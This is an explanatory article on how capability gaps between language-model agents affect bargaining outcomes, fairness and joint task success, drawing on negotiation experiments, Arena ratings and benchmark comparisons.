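# Capability gaps in groups of mixed language models: effects on cooperation, competition and fairness

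## What a capability gap between models is and how it is measured

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write a reply to whatever text it receives. People mostly use these models one at a time, as chatbots, but models now also interact with one another. Several may work on a software project for one owner, or two may negotiate a price on behalf of different people. The models in such a group are often not equally good. A capability gap is a difference in how well two models perform on a stated measure, such as the share of test problems each solves alone. The gap's effect on a group depends heavily on whether the members have the same goal. Research findings about the gap also depend on the measure chosen, and the common measures disagree more than one might expect.

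### Models, agents and families

On its own, a language model keeps no memory between requests and cannot act on anything outside the conversation. An agent is a language model with a goal and the means to act over several steps. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that combine several models, describes an agent as running in a loop. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from a memory store, reasons, and plans. It then picks one action, carries it out through a tool such as a web browser, and writes the outcome to memory before the next round. The prompts, memory, tools and program code around the model make up the agent's scaffold, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Two agents can run on the same model and still perform differently because one has a better scaffold, so a gap between agents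 is not always a gap between models.

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a training lineage, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. A model's tier is its place within the family by size or price. In late 2026, the Claude family had four tiers on general sale, from the expensive Fable through Opus and Sonnet to the small, cheap Haiku.

Two models can differ in strength, in family or in both. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's top general-access model, gives scores on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable and Opus belong to the same family but differ widely in strength on this test, while Opus and GPT-6 Astra come from different families and score almost the same. Fable and GPT-6 Astra differ in both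 respects, so an experimenter who pairs only those two cannot tell whether an odd result comes from the gap in strength or from differences in how the two companies train their models.

### Why groups become mixed

A mixed group, which many papers call heterogeneous, combines models of different tiers or families, while every agent in a homogeneous group runs on the same model.

An owner who assembles a mixed group usually does so to save money. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Anthropic's page *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices of $0.10 and $0.50 for that small model, one eightieth of Fable's. Anthropic recommends that a stronger model such as Fable or Opus plan the work and hand subtasks to many copies of Haiku. It also reports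 that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. If a thousand subagents wrote 10,000 tokens each, the writing would cost $400 on Fable and $5 on Haiku.

Specialisation is another reason to use several agents. Qi and colleagues note that as tasks grow, the skills they require become hard to fit into a single agent, because the instructions and material for one part of the job get in the way of another. This supports dividing the work, but a group of identical models with different prompts would also achieve that.

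Some mixing happens without the owner planning it. Fable's safeguards route many queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable Claude models, so an agent set to run on Fable may take some steps on a weaker model. Anthropic reports Fable's benchmark scores with these safeguards on, unless it notes otherwise.

Groups also become mixed because different principals bring different agents. A buyer picks one model and a seller picks another, so each principal controls only one side of the gap. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect large populations of agents to serve as personal assistants and representatives. Shared communication protocols are beginning to make encounters between such agents practical.

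### Cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive settings

Hammond and colleagues classify failures between agents by the agents' goals, and this classification also helps in studying capability gaps. Agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals can fall into conflict. In markets, where rivals are supposed to compete, agents can also collude at other people's expense.

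In a cooperative setting, the agents share one goal, as when two of them repair the same program for one owner, and only the quality of the joint result matters. In a purely competitive setting, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Most dealings between different principals fall between these two. Game theorists call these mixed-motive settings, in which the parties gain from agreement but disagree over how to divide the gain.

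Suppose the seller of a used van would rather keep it than accept less than $6,000, and the buyer would rather walk away than pay more than $8,000. These are their reservation prices, the worst price at which each still prefers a deal to no deal. The $2,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from the sale. At a price of $7,000, each side gains $1,000. At $7,800, the seller gains $1,800 and the buyer gains $200, so the buyer is still better off than without a deal. If the two agents fail to agree, they lose the whole $2,000. If the reservation prices were reversed, there would be no surplus, and a competent agent would leave without a deal.

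Haggling over price alone can divide the $2,000 but cannot add to it. Suppose, though, that delivery this week is worth $500 to the buyer and costs the seller $100. Including delivery in the deal raises the total to $2,400. A stronger agent on the seller's side might notice this option and make both principals better off, or it might just push the price up, or do both. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ask whether a more capable agent increases the joint surplus or extracts an unfair share of it.

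### Measures that disagree

To study a gap, researchers need a number for each model. The table below gives five such numbers for three leading models. The prices and ratings come from the 22 November list on Arena (2026), a website where members of the public compare chatbots. The task scores come from Anthropic.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
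| Price per million tokens, input and output blended | $32 | $16 | $8 |
| Arena rating | 1,502 | 1,507 | 1,527 |
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 41.1% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 64.8% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 53.9% |

Fable ranks first and Gemini last on price and coding score. The three models' Arena ratings are in exactly the opposite order. Labeling Fable "the strong agent" and Gemini "the weak agent" in a study would be correct on three of these measures but wrong on Arena rating and business workflows.

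Parameters are the numerical weights that a developer adjusts during training, and counting them is the simplest way to measure a model's size. The count is convenient when developers publish it, but the makers of the leading commercial models generally do not. It is also a poor way to rank models from different families. In an earlier list from Arena, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters had a rating of 1,342, OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion had 1,317, and Mistral Small with 24 billion had 1,274. The count is harder to interpret for designs such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Size also doesn't reflect training for a particular task. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned bargaining by trial and reward, and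 then extracted more than twice the surplus of far larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting.

Price is a public and easily compared measure of capability. Within one model family at one date, it probably tracks the developer's view of which model is stronger, but it is a poor guide otherwise. Haiku 5.5 is a clear improvement on Haiku 4.5 and costs a tenth as much. Price can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a fast mode for Opus 5.5, which gives quicker output from the same model, at $8 and $40 per million tokens. This is double the normal rate and the same as the standard price of Fable 5.2.

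**Reasoning-token budget.** Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much to allow, either as a number of tokens or as an "effort" level. This is useful in experiments because researchers can vary the budget while keeping the model, and so the family, fixed. But more reasoning does not always make a model more capable. On Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 has a rating of 1,503 at high effort and 1,496 in its listing without that setting, a difference that most users would never notice. Zhang and colleagues found that extra reasoning did not reliably improve bargaining results. Comparisons of different models can also involve unequal effort. In the table above, Gemini's coding score comes from a run at medium effort and Fable's from a run at extra-high effort.

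The most direct way to measure a capability gap is to compare the models' solo accuracy on the task they will share, such as writing a piece of code. The solo scores also provide a baseline for judging the group. They do not carry over well to other tasks, as the reversal between coding and business workflows shows. Even on one test, which model is ahead can depend on the scoring method. On AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a fixed list of criteria, but Opus leads by 1,800 to 1,785 on the test's Elo score. A more basic limit is that some tasks, such as bargaining, have no solo version. A model that solves a problem correctly may also explain it badly to a partner or give in when the partner objects.

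### Arena Elo

Papers on unequal agents often measure capability by a model's rating on Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Arena was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, and papers refer to its ratings as Elo under either of those names. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the rating method with a dataset of 100,000 votes. By 22 November 2026, the text ranking covered 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes.

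On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the public list. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that closely resembles the Elo system in chess.

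The method gives each model a positive strength *s* and assumes that model A beats model B with probability *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Ratings are these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where 400 points correspond to a factor of ten. If *d* is A's rating minus B's, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *s*(A) gives

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is about 0.64, so the stronger model has an expected score of 64%. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 is about 0.91, so its expected score is about 91%, or odds of ten to one. These predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them, and a rating of 1,500 has no meaning outside the pool of models that produced it.

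Current gaps at the top are small on this scale. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 25 points, which gives it an expected score of about 54%. The top fifteen models span 34 points, so the first has an expected score of 55% against the fifteenth. Even IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and a rating of 1,305, would have an expected score of 22% against Carbon. A model 400 points below Carbon would be rated nearly 180 points lower than Granite, in a part of the list made up mostly of older models. Models far apart in Elo therefore tend to differ in age and family as well as strength.

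The larger problem is that Arena ratings record which chat answers people preferred, and so provide no direct evidence about how models bargain or share information with a teammate. In chess, Elo summarises games in which the two players faced each other, whereas on Arena two models answer the same person separately and neither responds to the other. Arena describes its text ranking as a test of "everyday chat". Since June 2026 it has also run a separate ranking for agents, which uses votes along with signals such as retries and users' disapproval.

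Voters' preferences also depend on more than the substance of an answer. When Arena estimated and removed the effect of answer length and formatting in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the day, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two further biases in votes from a new format, in which ordinary chats turn into comparisons partway through. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added terms to its statistical model to correct for both. Developers may also test several unreleased variants on the site before choosing one, which could favour variants that were merely lucky in the vote. Arena's policy partly guards against this by marking the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive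 after release.

A single rating also averages over all voters and all kinds of prompts. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues against relying on one global ranking for this reason. It also notes that the public data do not identify voters, so one person may have cast many of the votes.

Arena Elo is still useful because it covers hundreds of models on one scale, which no task-specific test does. A gap of several hundred points almost certainly reflects a real difference in general ability, but early evidence suggests that this ability may not carry over to group work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that Arena Elo explained only 2.5% of the variation in group performance across eight models. *PieArena* (2026) measures bargaining ability more directly, by rating models on the payoffs they obtain in negotiations.

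## Bargaining between unequal agents

When two agents bargain for different principals, a capability gap can change both the parties' total gain and how they divide it. Most experiments so far find that stronger agents raise the total somewhat and take a larger share for their own side. Whether the weaker side is better off depends on which effect is larger, so it can't be determined from a study that reports only prices or only total gains.

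### The size of the surplus and its division

Suppose a machine costs its seller 40 to make and is worth 100 to a buyer. Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both better off than no sale, and the surplus is 60. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing such a gain. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so the product is

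(*p* − 40) × (100 − *p*)

The product of the two sides' gains is largest at a price of *p* = 70, where each side gains 30 and the product is 900. At a price of 82, the seller gains 42 and the buyer 18, so the product falls to 756 and the seller gets 70% of the surplus.

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. The parties leave no possible gain unclaimed, and parties in identical positions gain equally. The deal does not change if one party's gains are measured in different units, or if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. The rule splits the surplus evenly when the parties bargain over a single price, but it may not when they divide a set of items and can't make up differences in money.

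The solution also depends on what each side could get elsewhere. If the buyer can buy the same machine from another seller for 80, it will pay no more than that here. The surplus from this deal shrinks to 40, and the Nash price drops to 60. A low price may therefore reflect the buyer's good alternative rather than its negotiating skill, so most of the experiments below fix the value of no deal at zero.

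Now suppose the seller has a stronger agent, which finds that the buyer would also pay for installation, raising the surplus to 80. If the buyer gets 30% of the larger surplus, it gains 24, which is less than the 30 it would have gained from an even split of the original 60. If it gets 40%, it gains 32 and is better off. The break-even share is 30/80, or 37.5%, so the buyer can benefit from a stronger counterpart while getting clearly less than half. The comparison depends on what the buyer would otherwise have gained. A buyer that would have paid 82 and gained 18 is better off even with 24.

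Agents can also lose the surplus by failing to agree. An agent that gets half of the original surplus of 60 when it makes a deal, but makes one in only four of five negotiations, gains 24 on average. An agent that accepts 40% of the surplus and always makes a deal gains the same amount.

### Larger totals and larger shares

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of these two effects, using more than 30 models in over 5,000 games. They varied the models' capability, the number of agents, and how strongly the agents' interests conflicted. The agents played three kinds of multi-turn game: dividing a set of items, negotiating a treaty, and participatory budgeting, in which a group decides which shared projects to fund.

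Zhang and colleagues measured unfairness with an exploitation index, which compares an agent's payoff with its share under a chosen fairness baseline. In the machine sale, the Nash bargaining solution gives each side 30, so a seller that gains 42 gets 40% more than the baseline. A Princeton senior thesis from the same project, with the same title (April 2026), uses the Nash solution as the baseline for items and treaties. For participatory budgeting it uses Lindahl cost sharing, a rule from the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl in which people pay for a shared project according to how much they benefit from it. Suppose a project costs 90 and is worth 100 to one agent and 50 to a weaker one. In this simple case, the first agent should pay 60 and the second 30, for gains of 40 and 20. If the first agent talks the second into splitting the cost evenly, the gains become 55 and 5, so the weaker agent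 loses most of its benefit even though the total gain is unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues found that higher capability raised both the joint gain and the amount that stronger agents extracted from weaker ones. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of frontier models they tested. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. They also found that more capability did not always bring better results when interests conflicted strongly.

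Outcomes were more stable across capability gaps in treaty bargaining than in the other two games, possibly because a treaty has several clauses. The parties can compromise on each clause, and an agent that concedes on one can recover some of the loss on another, whereas an indivisible item goes entirely to one side. But the thesis finds the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and treaty bargaining, and it describes participatory budgeting as limited more by coordination when money is scarce. Treaty outcomes could be both stable and exploitative if the stronger side takes more than its fair share but takes little extra as the gap widens. The signs of exploitation are therefore a reason not to treat treaties as safe for the weaker party.

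Zhang and colleagues rank models by Arena Elo, so the models' age and family may explain some of the differences they found. Experiments within a single family come closer to isolating the effect of strength.

### Different tiers of one family

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, some of which paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. In the game, a manufacturer with a cost of $30 per unit sells to a retailer that charges customers $60. The two must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knows whether to expect demand for about 80 units or about 40. The agents exchange messages and formal offers for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything without a deal.

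In this game, the quantity ordered determines the total surplus, and the payment only divides it. Each unsold unit wastes $30 and each missed sale forgoes $30, so the best order equals the expected demand. Liang and Xu define efficiency as a contract's surplus as a percentage of the maximum possible.

The mixed pairs always reached agreement. Their efficiency was 96.8%, against 96.1% for pairs running on the same model, a difference that could be chance. But the division of the surplus varied a good deal. When GPT-5-mini sold, a GPT-5-mini buyer got 41.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3%. When GPT-5.2 sold, the same two buyers got 35.2% and 37.9%. The stronger model did better in both roles, and it earned an average of $931 selling to the weaker one, against $680 with the roles reversed. If both principals upgrade from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, the buyer's share falls from 41.9%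 to 37.9%, so a buyer can pay for a better model and still get a smaller share.

A tournament at Yale University gives a second comparison within a model family. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models. Each model played as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself, using the same 600 product listings, 400 of which allowed a profitable deal. Each agent knew only its own reservation price, and the seller always opened with a listing price. The models date from 2025, so they are well behind the current frontier.

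The table gives each model's average share of the surplus in the 400 listings where a deal was possible. The last two columns show this share multiplied by the proportion of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Buyer, with failed deals as zero | Seller, with failed deals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
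| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Among Google's models, the larger Pro beat the smaller Flash by about 21 points as a buyer and 15 as a seller. The worst result for any buyer was Flash's against o3, where it kept only 11.6% of the surplus. In the machine sale, that would be about 7 of the 60.

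These agents bargained only over price, so they could not enlarge the surplus, but they could waste it by failing to agree. Stronger buyers wasted less, with o3 closing 98.0% of possible deals and Flash 86.4%. For sellers, the extra deals with o3 did not make up for the worse price. Sellers kept 75.7% of the surplus in completed deals with Flash and 52.8% in those with o3. Counting failed negotiations as zero, they averaged about 65% against Flash and 52% against o3, which in the machine sale means gains of 39 and 31. Stronger agents did not always close more deals, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest closing rate of the five sellers, at 91.7%.

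In both experiments, the gap between tiers affected how the agents divided the value much more than it affected the total value. This is probably partly because neither task gave a strong agent much room to find new sources of value, such as the installation in the machine sale. In Liang and Xu's same-model games, however, efficiency rose with tier across the nine models, from 91.0% for the lowest tier to 98.9% for the flagships, because weaker models chose worse quantities, more often failed to agree and sometimes signed contracts at a loss.

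### Models from different families

Capability predicts how the surplus is divided much less well when the two models come from different companies. Liang and Xu also ran 1,440 negotiations between the flagships of three families (GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max). All three are highly efficient when they bargain with copies of themselves, at 98.2%, 99.8% and 98.7% respectively. The table below shows the buyer's share of the surplus in both the same-model and mixed games.

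| Buyer | GPT-5.2 selling | Gemini 3 Pro selling | Qwen3-Max selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max is the weakest seller by a wide margin, whichever model it sells to, but it is the strongest buyer against every seller. Liang and Xu put Gemini first among buyers in the cross-family games, where it averaged 66.7%, but that average includes games against the lenient Qwen seller, which the Qwen buyer never faced. Against the same seller, Qwen does better than Gemini. GPT-5.2 is the weakest buyer of the three and about as good a seller as Gemini. No single ranking describes these models as negotiators, and a principal choosing among them would need to know whether the agent will buy or sell.

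Qwen's weakness as a seller also reduced the pair's combined gains. Efficiency was 91.9% when Qwen sold to GPT-5.2 and 94.0% when it sold to Gemini, but above 98% when either model sold to Qwen.

Liang and Xu describe these profiles but do not claim to know which part of each company's training produces them. The profiles also depend on the set-up. When the agents could exchange only numerical offers, the buyer's share in games between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. *The Illusion of Rationality*, by Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), reports similar imbalances in an older set of models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller of six but did poorly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, even though it scored close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks.

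*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests newer models against suppliers that follow fixed templates, so the results don't depend on a second model. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81.1% of the bargaining range, the most of 18 models, and Kimi K2.6 kept the least, at 59.6%. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's style, though some models moved by as many as thirteen places in the ranking when the style changed. Almost every completed negotiation with an honest supplier ended in a deal, so the models differed in the price they got but hardly at all in how often they reached a deal.

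### Deals that lose money

Some of the losses from a weak agent come from plain mistakes, which are a different problem from an unfavourable division of the surplus. If the buyer in the machine sale pays 110, for example, it loses 10 on a deal it should have refused.

*Towards Fair and Trustworthy Agent-to-Agent Negotiations in Consumer Settings* (2025), which Zhu and colleagues first released as *The Automated but Risky Game*, found both problems in sales of real consumer products. One agent bought and another sold, each with authority to close the deal. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. The first percentage is a share of the price and the second a share of profit, so they can't be compared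 directly. In the machine sale, a price 2% above 70 costs the buyer 1.4, or nearly 5% of its gain of 30, while a 14% cut in profit costs the seller 4.2, three times as much.

Individual errors could be far larger than these averages. In one case, an agent with a $500 budget agreed to pay $900. Ríos and colleagues, summarising the same study, add that some agents became deadlocked when a profitable deal was available.

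Liang and Xu counted how often an agent accepted a contract with a negative expected profit, although its instructions told it to refuse such contracts. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between models of the lowest tier, in 0.6% at the middle tier and never among flagships bargaining with themselves. Within the lowest tier, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which do not reason before they answer, made loss-making deals in 36.2% and 20.0% of their negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason first, made them in 2.9%. The two models with high rates are also the oldest, so it is unclear from this study whether reasoning or age explains the difference. In four out of five cases, the buyer overestimated the revenue it would earn from the goods.

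In the Yale tournament, almost no agent accepted a loss when a profitable deal existed, but when no such deal was possible, a strong counterpart could push some agents into one. With o3 as the buyer and no surplus available, GPT-4.1 sold below its own cost in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. No other buyer induced such errors in more than 0.4% of cases on average. The o3 buyer almost never paid more than its own valuation.

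Deals that break the principal's limit are easier to prevent than poor deals within it. A short program can compare each price with the limit before the agent can accept, and Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check of this sort for weaker models. The check would have stopped the $900 purchase, but it would not have helped a buyer that paid 95 for the machine, since 95 is within the limit.

### Opening offers and concessions

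When a deal is profitable for both sides, the best-supported explanation of who gets more is how high or low the opening offer was. The first number shifts the other party's idea of a reasonable price, an effect negotiation researchers call anchoring. In the Yale tournament, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average when selling, while the other four models opened at about twice their cost. As a seller, o3 then conceded faster than any other model, which may be why its high openings did not lead to more failed deals. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model.

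Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as a form of price discrimination, in which the seller starts high and uses the sequence of concessions to learn how much a particular buyer will pay. A buyer that concedes quickly reveals this. Flash conceded the most as a buyer and got both the worst prices and the fewest deals. All the models had the same instructions, which included advice to open aggressively and pace concessions, so the differences show how well each model carried out a strategy rather than whether it could devise one. With only five models, these findings are also only correlational.

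Making the first offer is not enough by itself to win a large share of the surplus, and the content of the offer seems to matter more than who makes it. When DeepSeek-V3 bargained with a copy of itself, the seller made the first offer but got only 51.5% of the surplus. The o3 seller got 67.7% in the same situation. In Liang and Xu's supply game, buyers got 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they did not.

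Greater general ability doesn't appear to protect a model against anchoring. Ríos and colleagues ran 100 sales in which a model bargained with itself, and measured the correlation between the first offer and the final price after adjusting for the parties' valuations. It was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was the only model in their study that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Sellers with quite different costs also often opened at the same round number, such as 50. A strong model may thus do well by setting better anchors while remaining just as sensitive to anchors itself.

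*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* reaches a similar conclusion by another method. It uses auctions, markets and public-goods games simple enough that a Nash equilibrium can be calculated. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium predicts how rational players would act and is separate from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard for dividing gains. Language models conceded more than the equilibrium predicts and were vulnerable to anchoring and pressure. Exploitability here means a weakness that any competent opponent could use, whereas the exploitation index measures how much an opponent actually took.

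Evidence from a large competition complicates the case for aggression. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a tournament in which entrants wrote the instructions for negotiating agents. Liang and Xu report that it eventually ran 182,812 negotiations with prompts from 286 people. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warmer agents achieved better outcomes. This may not conflict with the result on anchoring, since an agent can open with a high number and remain friendly. The competition shows that instructions matter apart from the choice of model, but how much they matter is less clear. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where Claude agents traded books for employees, the model had a larger effect on negotiating outcomes than the instructions. Anthropic's earlier *Project Deal* had used a similar marketplace to test whether stronger models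 would have an advantage.

### Patience

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled how patience affects bargaining. In his model, two parties take turns proposing a division, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal. A party's patience is measured by its discount factor, the fraction of that value it retains after one more round. A party with a factor of 0.9 therefore loses less by waiting than one with a factor of 0.4.

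Call the parties A and B, and their discount factors *a* and *b*. A rational proposer offers the other side exactly what that side could get by refusing and making the next proposal. If *x* is A's share when A proposes and *y* is B's share when B proposes, then

1 − *x* = *b* × *y* and 1 − *y* = *a* × *x*

Solving these gives

*x* = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*)

If both factors are 0.9, A gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If B's factor drops to 0.4, A gets 0.6/0.64, or about 94%.

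Liang and Xu put discount factors into their prompts and told each agent both values. In the mixed pairs of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when they were the patient side and about 26% when the seller was. Swapping the models' roles changed the buyer's share by only 17 points. However, the agents responded to the discount factors less than theory predicts. Across all the same-model games, impatient buyers got 40.2% of the surplus instead of the predicted share of about 13%, and patient buyers got 70.9% instead of about 91%. Models seem to pull the result toward an even split.

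Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single driver of the division. It accounts for 90% of the variation that their analysis explains, but the analysis explains only about 15% of all the variation in the buyer's share. It also uses games in which both agents ran on the same model, so it can't measure the effect of a capability gap within a negotiation. The results from mixed pairs are better evidence, and they still suggest that patience matters more than model tier. But patience here is a discount factor given in the prompt, which either principal could change, so a stronger model doesn't have more of it.

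Stronger models may be more willing to hold out. Negotiations averaged 2.46 rounds when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini and 2.03 when the roles were reversed, and Liang and Xu conclude that the stronger model uses the extra rounds to increase its profit. Other evidence makes it doubtful that the extra rounds themselves increase profit. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, negotiations became shorter and the division stayed the same. In the Yale tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro bargained for about seven rounds and the weaker Flash for under six as a buyer, which fits their explanation, but o3 did better than Pro with slightly shorter negotiations. It seems more likely that strong agents negotiate for longer because they refuse poor offers, and that they get better prices by refusing.

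Holding out can also reduce the total surplus. Models in the supply game needed 2.98 rounds on average, while rational players would need 1.25. The models captured 95.4% of the possible surplus without discounting for delay, but only 66.2% with it. Discounting also erased the flagships' advantage. They captured 65.3%, about the same as the lowest tier, because they took more rounds to agree. A round lasts seconds for software agents, so the real loss from delay is often much smaller than this. It could be large where a person must approve each round.

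### Knowing what the other side wants

A stronger agent might do better because it understands its counterpart better. The best use of this knowledge is to trade across issues. For example, if a car buyer cares a lot about fast delivery and the seller cares little about it, the seller should offer fast delivery and ask for a higher price in return.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested how information about the other side's priorities affects negotiations between language models. Two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, trade-in value and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They also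 read the models' written reasoning to see what each agent believed about the other.

The agents identified their counterpart's priorities accurately and early, but this did not reliably help them. When only the seller had the information, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse, because the seller used what it knew to give the buyer what the buyer wanted without consistently asking for something in return. Information raised the combined result slightly, from 1.096 when neither side had it to 1.148 when both did, on a scale where each side's best possible outcome counts as 1. The final agreement followed the first proposed price much more closely than it followed the agents' actual priorities.

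Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents, before each offer, to name one term to concede and one to demand. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Both sides always ran on the same model, so the experiment does not compare strong and weak agents, but it suggests that reading the other side better is not enough to produce a better deal. A more recent model might make better use of the same information.

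### More reasoning

Principals can also pay for longer reasoning, but it did not reliably improve results in Zhang and colleagues' games. Liang and Xu compared GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high effort and found no significant change in the division or in efficiency before discounting. Higher effort did reduce the number of rounds, which helps when delay reduces the payoff. However, their medium-effort games paired GPT-5.2 with itself, so the comparison is better evidence about both sides thinking longer than about one side doing so.

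These results are consistent with the low error rates of reasoning models. Some reasoning helps an agent calculate whether a price covers the cost. Once it can do that reliably, further reasoning may repeat the calculation without leading the agent to open higher or refuse more often. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose using the extra computation to simulate the opponent. Their agents adapt over repeated negotiations, so the benefit would depend on having met the same opponent before.

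Training changes bargaining behaviour more directly. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on records of a larger model bargaining with itself. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals they closed. A second stage of trial-and-reward training against GPT-4.1 restored the number of deals but lost part of the gain in share, because the reward did not distinguish between walking away from a bad offer and accepting it. The 30-billion-parameter model bargained better than GPT-5.4 after trial-and-reward training, which suggests that a better reward could avoid much of that loss.

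## Joint tasks with strong and weak partners

When a strong and a weak agent cooperate, the weak one can spoil the joint result, barely affect it, or raise it above what the strong agent would achieve alone. The outcome depends on how the task combines their work and how well they communicate.

### Tasks that need both agents and tasks that need only one

Suppose a strong agent succeeds at its work 90% of the time and a weak one 60% of the time, and their failures are independent. If the task needs both to succeed, the pair succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If one success is enough and someone can recognise the right answer, the pair fails only when both agents fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 96%.

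| Pair | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong agents | 81% | 99% |
| One strong, one weak | 54% | 96% |
| Two weak agents | 36% | 84% |

Replacing the weak agent with a second strong one adds 27 percentage points when the task needs both agents, but only 3 when either can do it alone. An owner with a limited budget should therefore spend it on replacing the weak agent for tasks that need both, and could leave the pair as it is for tasks that need only one.

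The psychologist Ivan Steiner, writing about human groups, distinguished conjunctive tasks, in which the weakest member determines the result, from disjunctive tasks, in which the best member does. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. Steiner expected groups of similar skill to suit conjunctive tasks and groups of mixed skill to suit disjunctive ones. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (2024) found support for both expectations in simulated pairs of agents.

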